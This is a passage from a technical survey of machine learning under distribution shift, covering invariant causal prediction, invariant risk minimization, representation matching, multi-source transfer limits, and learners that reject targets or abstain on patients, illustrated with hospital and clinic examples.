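| Dust and test | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

Dust is the only feature in both of the sets that pass, so the procedure returns dust, the one true cause.

With probability at least 1 − α, every feature that the procedure returns belongs to S*. The test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α. When S* is not rejected, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains only features in S*. The guarantee therefore depends only on this one test being right, even though 40 features have about 1.1 trillion subsets. To save computation, Peters and colleagues suggest assuming that there are few causes. If there are at most three causes, only 10,701 subsets need testing.

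The learner does not need to know what differs between the hospitals. It can even split one hospital's records into artificial environments, for example by year of birth, as long as the splitting variable is not an effect of the label. Splitting by the blood test would break the invariance, because patients with high results are sicker than their dust exposure predicts.

### Why the result can be empty or too small

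The guarantee only limits false discoveries, so an empty result satisfies it. Suppose the two hospitals have the same distribution of dust exposure and differ only in their laboratories, one of which reports test results 3 points too high. Severity then has the same distribution in both hospitals, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the intersection is empty.

The intersection can also be empty when features nearly duplicate each other. If years spent in mining almost determine dust exposure, a limited sample may not give enough evidence to reject either feature. The set containing only years and the set containing only dust then both pass, and they share no features.

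The procedure can also miss two causes when their effects offset each other. In an example from Peters and colleagues, the label is X₁ + X₂ + noise. In the first hospital, X₂ is −X₁ + noise, as when doctors adjust a treatment to offset a risk factor. The second hospital fixes X₁ at 0, and the third fixes X₂ at 0. If the noise terms in X₁ and X₂ have the same distribution, the label has the same distribution in all three hospitals, so the procedure finds neither cause.

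The number of environments needed to find every direct cause depends on what changes between them. For linear models with Gaussian noise and unlimited data, Peters and colleagues prove that it is enough to have a baseline environment plus, for each feature, an environment that changes that feature alone. With 40 features, that makes 41 environments. They also prove that two environments can be enough if the second rescales each feature's noise by a separate random factor.

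An incomplete result can be a poor basis for prediction. If smoking and dust both cause the disease, the sets {smoking, dust} and {smoking, years in mining} may both pass. The procedure then returns only smoking, the variable they share, but the relationship between smoking and the disease may vary between sources because dust is left out. Even a complete list of causes omits effects of the disease that would help predict it, such as the test.

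### Stable in the sources, unstable in the target

Dust and the test passed together because both hospitals' laboratories work the same way. If the clinic's laboratory were faulty, the test would be misleading, but if there were an unrecorded infection, using dust alone would be the worse choice. The hospitals' data would be the same in both cases, as in the earlier example with two blood tests.

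Data from fifty more hospitals would not help if none of them had a faulty laboratory or an outbreak of this infection. A few scans from the clinic could expose either problem.

### Invariant risk minimization

Testing feature sets makes sense when each column of the data is a meaningful quantity. In an X-ray the columns are pixels, and no subset of pixels causes a diagnosis. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the features as well. One of its test problems uses images of handwritten digits, with a label that depends on whether the digit is below 5. The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time in every environment. Its colour does so 80 and 90 per cent of the time in the two training environments but only 10 per cent in the target. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour, although the change from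 80 to 90 per cent is a sign that colour is unreliable.

The method looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns an input into features, and a final predictor w that is the best one for those features in every environment at once:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to R_e(w∘Φ) ≤ R_e(w′∘Φ) for every environment e and every alternative w′.

Here R_e is the risk in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. Because this problem is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They let Φ output the prediction itself and minimize

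Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)²],

where w is now a single number that multiplies every prediction. If making all predictions slightly larger or smaller would lower the risk in some environment, the slope there is not zero.

Their main example has the same structure as the dust example, but dust and the noise in severity both have variance 10 in hospital 1 and 20 in hospital 2. The noise in the test still has variance 1. Invariant causal prediction rejects every set of predictors. It rejects even dust alone, because the residual variance doubles from hospital 1 to hospital 2, although the best prediction from dust is the same in both.

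Dust alone has risks of 10 and 20 in the two hospitals. The test alone, with the weight 0.97 that fits the pooled data best, has a risk of about 1 in both, so ordinary training relies on the test. A slightly smaller weight would lower the risk in hospital 1, and a slightly larger one would lower it in hospital 2. The slopes of the risk are 0.62 and −0.62, and penalizing them gives dust the better score once λ exceeds about 36. The only linear predictors with no penalty in either hospital are dust with weight 1 and the predictor that always returns 0, which has twice the risk. Two environments are therefore enough for training to choose dust when λ is large enough.

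### How many environments the linear case needs

This success depends on having only one unreliable feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses classification with any number of unreliable features. In its model, ill and healthy patients differ in some invariant features by the same amount in every environment, and in d_e environmental features by amounts that depend on the environment. The learner sees a mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from E environments.

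If the mixture is linear and E is greater than d_e, then apart from degenerate cases, every linear solution that satisfies the constraint ignores the environmental features. If E is at most d_e and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some solution that uses environmental features also satisfies the constraint and has lower risk in the sources than the best invariant predictor. The objective then favours that solution over the invariant predictor, even with unlimited data.

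A case with two hospitals and two environmental features shows why. All features have variance 1, and half of the patients are ill. An invariant sign averages 1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones. Sign A averages 2 in ill patients in hospital 1 and 1 in hospital 2, and sign B does the reverse. Healthy patients have the opposite averages. Each sign alone varies in usefulness, but the sum A + B averages 3 in ill patients in both hospitals, so the best way to use it is the same in both. Suppose A and B average −2 and −1 in ill patients at the clinic. The error rates are:

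| Features used | Both hospitals | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant sign | 16% | 16% |
| A + B | 1.7% | 98% |
| Invariant sign and A + B | 1.0% | 93% |

All three predictors satisfy the constraint, and the invariant one has the highest source risk. A third hospital where A and B both average 1 in ill patients would rule out the other two, because A + B would average only 2 there and no other combination of A and B is equally useful in all three hospitals.

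With 10 invariant and 990 environmental features, the learner needs 991 environments. An earlier regression theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than 1,090 for a representation with 10 features. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. But few real medical datasets come from hundreds of hospitals that differ in hundreds of independent ways.

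The penalized version can also miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems, and can predict worse in new environments than ordinary training, according to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021). These failures occur even with unlimited data, and Kamath and colleagues found the method extremely fragile when samples are finite.

### Nonlinear predictors far from the sources

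Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a nonlinear predictor can score almost perfectly on the penalized objective without being invariant in a new environment. To construct one, they draw balls in the space of environmental features, one around the average ill patient of each source and one around the average healthy patient. The predictor uses only invariant features inside these balls, near the training data, but everywhere else it uses all features, as ordinary training would.

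With 1,000 environmental features, at most one training record in 37 trillion falls outside balls with a radius about 22 per cent larger than a typical patient's distance from the average. The penalty is therefore almost zero, and no realistic sample would include a patient for whom this predictor differs from the invariant one. But if the clinic's averages are far enough from those of every source, nearly all its patients fall outside the balls. If the link between the environmental features and the label is also reversed there, and strong enough, the error rate can exceed 97 per cent.

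The theorem shows that the objective does not exclude this predictor, not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several later variants of the method, including one that penalizes differences in risk between environments. A guarantee would require sources that roughly cover all possible environments, and in that case they expect ordinary training to do just as well.

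### Representations trained to look alike

Another approach uses the clinic's undiagnosed records. It trains a representation whose distribution is the same in source and target, together with a predictor that has low source risk. For example, in a domain-adversarial network, a second network is trained to predict each record's origin from the learned features, and the features are adjusted until those predictions fail. This reduces two of the three terms in the bound on target risk, the source risk and the discrepancy, but it can increase the third, the joint error.

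*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which the lowest combined source and target error of any single rule grows from 0 to 1. Suppose a measurement is spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the city, where patients above −1/2 are ill, and between 1 and 2 at the clinic, where patients below 3/2 are ill. The rule "ill if the value is between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies everyone correctly in both places.

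Now suppose the representation adds 1 to each city value and subtracts 1 from each clinic value. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But an ill city patient with value −0.25 and a healthy clinic patient with value 1.75 both end up at 0.75. In the city everyone above 1/2 is now ill, while at the clinic everyone below 1/2 is. At each point, any rule based on the new value is wrong in exactly one of the two places, so its two error rates sum to 1, and a predictor with no source errors is wrong about every clinic patient.

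A representation that maps clinic values x to 2 − x would have worked. It also matches the distributions, and under it everyone above 1/2 is ill in both places. Both representations have the same source risk and match the distributions equally well, so only target labels or outside knowledge can distinguish them.

Matching also fails when label proportions differ. Suppose 30 per cent of city patients and 5 per cent of clinic patients have pneumonia. If the representations match exactly, any predictor that uses them classifies the same share s of patients as ill in both places. It misclassifies at least |s − 0.30| of the city's patients and |s − 0.05| of the clinic's, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.25. A predictor that makes no errors in the city therefore misclassifies at least a quarter of the clinic's patients.

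The paper proves a bound that also covers inexact matches:

R_P(h) + R_Q(h) ≥ ½ · (D_label − D_rep)².

D_label is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. D_rep is the same distance between the distributions of the representations, and the bound applies when D_label is at least as large as D_rep. The bound can be very loose. With the pneumonia rates above and exactly matched representation distributions, it is only 0.04. In the example with shifted values it is 0, although the error rates sum to 1.

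In the paper's experiments on collections of digit images with different label proportions, target accuracy rose for about the first ten iterations of adversarial training and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Someone who watched only source accuracy would therefore have trained for too long.

### Choosing which invariance to require

The methods so far differ in what they require to stay the same across environments. Invariant risk minimization requires the best prediction given the features to be the same in every environment, whereas matching requires the features to have the same distribution. A third option requires the features to have the same distribution among patients with the same label, which suits symptoms that a disease causes. A learner that imposes the wrong requirement may discard useful features.

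Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to use the data to choose among the three requirements. They assume that one of three causal structures, each corresponding to one requirement, generated all the sources. Their method measures how far a representation violates each requirement and, during training, shifts weight towards the requirement that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. The method needs at least two sources. They prove that it identifies the right structure if, among other conditions, the sources differ in the distributions of inputs, of inputs given the label, and of labels given the input.

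This requirement is about how the sources vary, as in invariant causal prediction, and does not grow with the number of features. But it applies only to the sources, and the clinic may have a different causal structure.

### When every source has the same best classifier

Suppose the search for invariance has succeeded, and one classifier is the best in H for every source and for the target. Pooling many small sources should then be an easy way to learn it. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, prove that no algorithm can be sure of benefiting from the sources unless it knows more about them. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

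- The class H contains at least three classifiers and has finite VC dimension, and some h* in H is best for every source and the target.
- Every distribution P, including the target, satisfies the noise condition P(h ≠ h*) ≤ C · E_P(h)^β for all h in H, with β at least 0 but below 1 and C ≥ 2.
- Each source has a transfer exponent ρ, possibly infinite, such that E_Q(h) ≤ 3 · E_P(h)^(1/ρ) for all h in H. The learner does not know which sources have small exponents.
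- Each source supplies n labelled examples, with 1 ≤ n < 2/β − 1, and the number of sources is large enough.

For β = 0, the noisiest case, n can be any number. For β = 0.1 it can be at most 18, and for β = 0.5 at most 2.

For every learner, some collection of sources and a target that meet these conditions lead to an expected target excess risk of at least a constant times

min{1, n_Q^(−1/(2 − β))},

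where n_Q is the number of target labels. For a fixed class, this is the rate of target-only learning. Yet a learner that also receives a ranking of the sources by transfer exponent can reach any desired excess risk on the same data, given enough sources.

A simplified version of the proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether patients with a certain record are more likely to be ill or healthy, and thousands of practices each supply five diagnosed patients with that record. In ten informative practices, all five diagnoses match the right answer. In 10,000 others, illness and health are almost equally likely. About 625 of these practices report five identical diagnoses by chance. The number that report five ill patients minus the number that report five healthy ones has a standard deviation of 25, and the informative practices change this difference by only 10.

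Even the best method is then right only about 66 per cent of the time, and only 55 per cent with 100,000 uninformative practices. Someone who knew which practices were informative would need only one diagnosis from one of them.

This problem does not arise with a single source, because the cautious comparison of the source model with the target-only model protects the learner up to constants. With many sources, there are too many combinations to compare. Hanneke and Kpotufe leave open whether larger samples from each source would let the learner rank the sources. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) found a similar gap between informed and uninformed learners however large those samples are.

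Pooling all the data is not safe either. In the noisiest case, Hanneke and Kpotufe construct a source and a target that share the same best classifier, with 12,800 source labels and 40 target labels. Training on the pooled labels gives an expected target excess risk of at least 1/4, while training on the 40 target labels alone achieves the usual target-only rate.

Pooling is nearly optimal, however, when β = 1, which includes the case of noise-free labels. It also works well if a fixed share of the data comes from sources with small transfer exponents. Otherwise, an approximate ranking of the sources is enough, because mistakes matter only if they move a source across the cut-off between those worth using and the rest. A clinic whose patients change gradually may have such a ranking, since its most recent records are likely to be the most relevant.

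## Guarantees that allow rejection, abstention or a weaker benchmark

Each approach so far obtains low target risk by assuming something about how the clinic can differ from the city. A developer can also guarantee less, by refusing to supply a model to a clinic that looks too different, letting the model abstain on some patients, or promising only to match another predictor's performance. Refusing and abstaining still require some rule in the hypothesis class to be accurate in both places. Matching another predictor requires no link between the city and the clinic, but that predictor may itself have high target risk.

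### Rejecting the whole target

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a predictor. In the basic version, some rule in the class labels every patient correctly in both places, so the joint error λ is zero. The learner has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

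- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its predictor has a target risk of at most ε.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by rejecting every clinic.

One test uses the rules that are consistent with the source data. Suppose "ill if the protein is above t" is correct in both places for some t, and the city's diagnoses show that t lies between 49 and 51. The remaining rules all agree about patients outside that range, so the learner can be wrong only about patients inside it. The learner counts how many of the clinic's records fall in the range. If 1 per cent do, the target risk is at most about 1 per cent, however much the clinic's other patients differ from the city's. If 40 per cent do, the learner rejects. When nothing has shifted, a large city sample leaves few patients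 in the range, so the learner accepts, as completeness requires.

The same test works for halfspaces, which classify a patient as ill if a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, provided the boundary passes through the centre of the data. Suppose there are 100 independent Gaussian features and the city's data determine the boundary's direction to within 0.001 radians. The remaining rules then disagree on only 0.8 per cent of city patients.

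The test fails if the boundary is far from the centre. Suppose the disease is so rare that no patient in the city sample has it. The sample then contains almost no information about the boundary's direction, and the remaining rules disagree about every patient who is far enough from the centre. With 100 features and a boundary ten standard deviations out, about half of all city patients are that far from the centre, so the test would reject even without a shift.

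For such cases, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of the features, their squares and products, and higher powers. If the clinic's moments match the city's, few clinic patients can be far from the mean in any direction, so the rule "everyone is healthy" has low target risk. If the second moments match, at most about 6 per cent of clinic patients can lie beyond a boundary four standard deviations from the mean, and matching the sixth moments as well lowers this limit to 0.4 per cent.

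### What the tests cost

If computing time did not matter, the learner could simply estimate the discrepancy and reject when it is large. For a class of finite VC dimension this takes a moderate number of samples and limits the target risk to 2λ + ε. But every known algorithm for computing the discrepancy takes exponential time, even for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues avoid computing it by assuming that the source inputs have a known, convenient distribution. They assume nothing about the target inputs. With m features, the running times are roughly:

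| Rules | Source inputs | Joint error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the centre | Gaussian | any | polynomial in m and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | zero | m^(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | any | m^(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform yes-or-no features | any | m^(log(s/ε)) |

Ignoring constants, the exponent for general halfspaces at ε = 0.1 is about 2 if the joint error is zero and 100 otherwise.

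Some classes are much harder to test than to learn. Under a monotone rule, an extra symptom can never change a patient's label from ill to healthy. Learning monotone rules ordinarily takes time exponential in roughly √m. When m is large enough, a learner that must also certify its target risk needs at least 2^(0.04m) source examples or at least that many target examples.

When the joint error λ is not zero, acceptance guarantees only that the target risk is at most a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove a constant of 32 for the general method based on moments, so a joint error of 1.6 per cent allows a risk above 50 per cent. Better analysis may lower the constant, but no learner can remove the dependence on λ, because completeness requires the learner to accept when the clinic's records look exactly like the city's, even if every diagnosis is reversed.

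The interleaved protein levels cause the same problem. The cut-offs that make no errors in the city disagree about only 1 per cent of the clinic's patients. The learner therefore accepts the clinic, although all of these cut-offs fail there. The guarantee does not cover this case because the joint error is not zero.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a tighter guarantee for noisy labels. The usual goal is a target risk of at most λ plus the lowest source risk in the class, plus ε. If the best rule errs on 10 per cent of patients in both places, λ is 0.2 and this bound is 0.3 + ε. To remove the extra 0.1, Stavropoulos defines the shift multiaccuracy error of a predictor h as

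SM(h) = the largest value of Q(h ≠ f) − R_P(f) over all f in H.

The definition contains no target labels, so a learner can estimate SM(h) and try to make it small. As in the proof of the three-term bound, R_Q(h) is at most Q(h ≠ h*) + R_Q(h*), where h* is the rule that attains the joint error. Since Q(h ≠ h*) is at most SM(h) + R_P(h*), it follows that

R_Q(h) ≤ SM(h) + λ.

A learner that accepts only when SM(h) is at most ε therefore guarantees a bound of 0.2 + ε in the example. Stavropoulos also proves a lower bound on running time for algorithms that use the data only through averages, as gradient descent does. These algorithms need at least about m^(1/ε) time to meet this goal for halfspaces, even with Gaussian source inputs.

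Completeness requires acceptance only when the inputs have not shifted at all, so a learner that rejects every clinic whose records differ from the city's meets both conditions. The moment test nearly does this. If the clinic's patients are a few years older on average, it rejects the clinic when the sample is large enough, even if the city's rule is perfect there. Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that such tests do not adapt to every useful source, because they use no target labels. Forty confirmed diagnoses from the clinic could show that a rejected model works well there.

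### Abstaining on individual patients

A few unusual patients need not cost a clinic the whole model. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner abstain on single inputs. It returns a predictor h and a set S of inputs on which to use it, and two rates measure its performance:

- The error rate is the share of target inputs that are in S and that h labels wrongly.
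- The rejection rate is the share of source inputs outside S.

The guarantee limits both rates for any pair of input distributions, as long as one rule in the class labels every input correctly in both places. The rejection rate is measured on the source because no learner can limit it on the target. If none of the clinic's patients resemble anyone in the city, the learner may have to abstain on all of them.

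The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h that makes no errors on the source sample.
2. Look for another rule c in the class that also makes no errors there but disagrees with h on many target records. "Many" means more than a share ε of the target sample, counting only records that the algorithm still accepts.
3. If such a rule exists, reject every input on which c and h disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

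The correct rule is one of the candidates for c, so the algorithm cannot stop while h is wrong on accepted records that make up more than a share ε of the target sample. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a record in the source sample, so with enough data it rarely rejects new city patients.

Another example from Goldwasser and colleagues, put in clinical terms, shows why the learner needs the target records. Suppose everyone in the city sample is healthy, and people are ill if their protein level falls within some unknown range that contains none of the sampled values. That range could lie in any gap between neighbouring city values. Rejecting every gap would exclude nearly all future city patients. With the clinic records, the learner can reject only the gaps that contain many clinic patients and predict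 "healthy" elsewhere.

With n labelled source examples, n unlabelled target examples and VC dimension d, the error rate is at most 2ε* and the rejection rate at most ε*, with probability 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, the limits are 6.8 per cent for errors and 3.4 per cent for rejections. With 5,000 of each, the limit on errors is 79 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

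Apart from constants and logarithms, these rates shrink as √(d/n), compared with d/n for ordinary noise-free learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on √(d/n) in the worst case. The learner can lower one rate by raising the other, because an error rate of about ε comes with a rejection rate of about d/(nε). If d/n is 0.0001, for instance, it can have about 1 per cent errors and 1 per cent rejections, or about 0.1 per cent errors and 10 per cent rejections.

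The share of clinic patients on whom the learner abstains is at most the city rejection rate plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions. If city and clinic have no records in common, that distance is 1, and the learner may abstain on every clinic patient. A more useful bound covers records that are at most B times as common at the clinic as in the city. Rejected patients with such records make up a share of all clinic patients no larger than B times the city rejection rate. With a city rejection rate of 1 per cent and B = 3, that share is at most 3 per cent.

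Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on images of handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters and a second model to distinguish source images from target images, then rejected the images that looked most like target data. Half of the images in one target set were capitals, and half in another were near-copies of letters that the classifier got wrong. In both experiments, a suitable threshold gave few errors on the target and few rejections on the source. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to abstain without seeing target data, did very well with the capitals but was wrong about all the near-copies.

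A classifier may also abstain more often for some groups of patients than for others, and a rural clinic's least typical patients may be the ones who most need a diagnosis. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method instead of collecting representative data.

### Noise and computing time

Noise considerably weakens selective guarantees. If the best single rule for both places errs on a fraction a of patients in each, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and rejection rate are both below √(a/8), which is 5 per cent when a = 0.02.

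Rejectron also relies on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled sample, which is computationally intractable for many simple classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) avoids this when the source inputs have a suitable known distribution. Its method trains h on the source, then takes the patients that h classifies as ill and looks for a polynomial in their features whose average is much larger over the target than over the source. It rejects the patients for whom the polynomial is largest, and repeats this for patients that h classifies as healthy. Each step removes a much larger share of the target than of the source.

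The method is much faster than earlier ones for several classes, including DNF formulas. A DNF formula is like a list of symptom combinations, any one of which is enough for a diagnosis. If the formula has s combinations drawn from m yes-or-no features, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent in the source, the running time is about m^(log² s), compared with m^(√s) for earlier methods.

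Let a and b be the source and target risks of the rule that attains the joint error, and r the lowest source risk in the class. For a rejection rate of at most η, the error rate is then at most

b + (a + r)/η + ε.

If a, b and r are all 1 per cent, the limit is 21 per cent plus ε at a rejection rate of 10 per cent, and exceeds 100 per cent at a rejection rate of 2 per cent. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also study a tolerant form of testing whole targets, in which the learner must accept whenever the source and target inputs are close in total variation distance. This excludes learners that reject at the slightest shift.

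Rejecting whole clinics and abstaining on single patients are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, if the source inputs can have any distribution and some rule in the class is correct in both the city and the clinic. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* by turning rejections into abstentions. A learner that rejects a clinic has detected a difference between the two samples, which the proof uses to guess, slightly better than chance, whether a single patient comes from the city or the clinic. The proof then improves the guess by splitting the records into ever finer regions. The learner abstains in regions that are far more common at the clinic than in the city. It can predict anything in regions that are very rare at the clinic, and in the remaining regions it accepts and supplies a predictor.

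As a result, certifying halfspaces for arbitrary source distributions is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, a long-standing open problem that many researchers consider intractable, so efficient tests probably need an assumption about the source inputs. This obstacle no longer applies if the learner can, before seeing the target, request the diagnosis of any record it chooses.

### Matching the worst rule that passed

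Dwork and colleagues give their learner labelled data from k source hospitals and assume only that some rule in the class has a risk of at most α in every source. They assume nothing that links the sources to the target clinic, so this rule may be useless there.

The strict benchmark set contains every rule in the class whose risk is at most β in every source, for a chosen β above α. On any target, the learner's risk must be at most ε above the highest target risk in this set. The relaxed benchmark set also includes rules whose risk exceeds β in at most a fraction γ of the sources.

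Suppose there are ten source hospitals, β is 10 per cent and the class contains three rules:

| Rule based on | Error in nine hospitals | Error in the tenth | Error at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust exposure | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Blood test | 5% | 5% | 12% |
| Age | 6% | 30% | 35% |

The strict set contains the rules based on dust and the blood test, so the learner guarantees a risk of at most 12 per cent plus ε at the clinic. With γ = 0.1, the relaxed set also contains the age rule, and the guarantee weakens to 35 per cent plus ε.

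The guarantee uses the worst surviving rule as its benchmark because the sources give no reason to prefer one surviving rule to another. It is therefore only as good as the evidence from the sources. If a faulty laboratory raised the blood test rule's error at the clinic to 60 per cent, the strict guarantee would be 60 per cent plus ε. At the coin-toss clinic, the strict set contains every labelling that differs from the city's on at most a share β of the records. The worst of these typically errs on a share of about 1/2 + β of the clinic's patients. For β = 0.1, the guarantee is about 60 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin.

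### Why a few allowed failures save so much data

Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of source labels needed in the worst case over classes of VC dimension at most d is

- β/(β − α)² · k · (d + log(1/δ)) for the strict benchmark,
- β/(β − α)² · (1/γ) · (d + log(1/δ)) for the relaxed benchmark, with γ between 1/k and 1/4.

The common factor β/(β − α)² is roughly the number of labels needed to distinguish a risk of α from a risk of β. Let α = 0.05, β = 0.10, d = 100 and k = 1,000. Ignoring constants, logarithms and δ, meeting the strict benchmark takes 4 million labels. Allowing failure in 1 per cent of hospitals lowers this to 400,000, and allowing it in 10 per cent lowers it to 40,000.

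The strict benchmark requires many labels because a rule may fail in only one hospital. In the proof of the lower bound, the class contains k groups of rules, and each group fails in a different hospital. One other rule passes in every hospital, and it is the only rule that is accurate at the clinic. To find it, the learner has to rule out every group, so it needs enough labels from each hospital to detect the rules that fail there.

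A rule outside the relaxed set fails in more than a fraction γ of the hospitals, so it fails in a randomly chosen hospital with probability above γ. With γ = 0.01, the chance that such a rule fails in none of 300 randomly chosen hospitals is below 5 per cent, however many hospitals there are. Dwork and colleagues use this in an algorithm that repeatedly picks a random hospital and draws a small batch of labels from it. For each rule, the algorithm counts the batches on which the rule's error rate is above (α + β)/2, and it returns the rule with the lowest count.

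Finding one predictor that does well in all k sources takes far fewer labels, since the number grows with k + d instead of k · d. But that predictor may combine several rules and lie outside the benchmark set, so doing well in the sources does not bound its target risk. The methods that use fewer labels are enough if β is more than 2α and the class contains every majority vote of its rules.

If the source hospitals are random draws from a population of hospitals, the relaxed guarantee extends to that population. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough source hospitals, every rule in the relaxed set has a risk above β plus a small margin in at most about a fraction γ of the population. The learner still needs to sample from a large set of hospitals, but the total number of labels does not grow with k.

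### Adding a few target labels

Dwork and colleagues prove that the worst-case lower bounds on source labels, for both benchmarks, remain in force, up to constants, until the number of target labels reaches the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

At that point the learner can ignore the sources, because target-only learning with noisy labels needs the same number of labels. That number is about 40,000 for d = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and δ. If some benchmark rule makes no errors at the clinic, the threshold falls to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, or about 2,000, which again matches target-only learning.

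In the proof, source and target labels both provide information about the same hidden rule. Each noisy target label provides information of order ε², or 0.0025 when ε = 0.05. Forty of these labels provide about 0.1 in total, but identifying the rule requires about d = 100. The learner therefore needs nearly as many source labels as it would without any target labels.

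## Whether real shifts satisfy the assumptions

The lower bounds describe the worst pair of source and target that each assumption allows. A real city hospital and clinic may be a much easier pair, or they may violate the assumptions that would make transfer possible. Researchers have studied this by training models on data from one place or period and measuring their accuracy on data from another.

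### Which factor changes

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates 22 methods by training them on census and traffic records and testing them in other states, cities or years. In one task, a model trained on Californian census data predicts whether people in Puerto Rico earn at least $50,000 a year.

When accuracy fell, they estimated how much of the fall came from changed inputs and how much from changed labels given the inputs. The method re-weights the source and target records so that both samples have the same mix of inputs, concentrated on those common in both. If accuracy still differs between the re-weighted samples, q(y | x) must have changed.

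The table gives their results for seven settings. R² is the share of variation in target accuracy, across thousands of model configurations, that a linear fit to source accuracy accounts for.

| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed labels given inputs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
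| Taxi journey time | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last setting artificially, by resampling Californians to change the age mix, because covariate shift dominated so few of the natural cases. In 87 per cent of the 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in the distribution of labels given inputs explained over half of the fall (the paper's introduction gives 80 per cent). These figures describe what accounts for large falls in accuracy but don't measure how often such falls happen.

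Missing variables are a likely cause. In the Puerto Rican case, the two places differed most for college-educated people in business and educational jobs, which suggested that language mattered. Liu and colleagues then added each person's English proficiency from the census database. The accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, rose from 71.8 to 79.7 per cent in Puerto Rico, close to its 81.5 per cent in California. With this feature, covariate shift was a much better approximation of the difference between the two places. But they needed labelled Puerto Rican records to find the affected group, and the same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota.

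The same four researchers later extended the study to eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, so the larger study is not an independent replication. The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that changes in labels given inputs were again the most common kind of shift. Distributionally robust training did no better than ordinary training, and the choice of model class and training settings mattered more than the set of targets the method guarded against or the radius of that set.

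Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be rarer for images and text, where people usually assign the label by looking at the input. That is plausible for photographs of animals but less so in medicine, where the same haze on an X-ray came to suggest a different disease after 2020.

Newer models for tabular data have not removed the difficulty. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared a pretrained neural network for tables with XGBoost on nine data sets. These came from Liu and colleagues' collection and from Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt's *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Both models were more accurate under covariate shift than under conditional shift. XGBoost was the more accurate model in both cases, though by less under covariate shift. The tasks differ as well as the shifts, so part of the contrast may come from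 some tasks being harder.

### Whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy

The three-term bound allows models with the same source accuracy to have very different target accuracies. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a far more regular pattern in image classification. They evaluated each of more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and logistic regression to the deep networks of the time, on a source and a target test set. They then applied Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, to both accuracies and plotted one against the other.

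When target accuracy was plotted against source accuracy for 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version of it, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² = 0.996). For 162 models that classified satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, it was 0.88 for pretrained networks and 0.54 for networks trained from scratch. Models generally did worse on the target, but by a predictable amount. Training longer, changing the settings or adding source data moved a model along the same line.

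When this pattern holds, a developer can choose the best model for the target by source accuracy alone, but still needs target labels to locate the line and estimate that model's target accuracy. The pattern covers only models that people train in practice, whereas the weak modulus of transfer covers the worst rule in the class.

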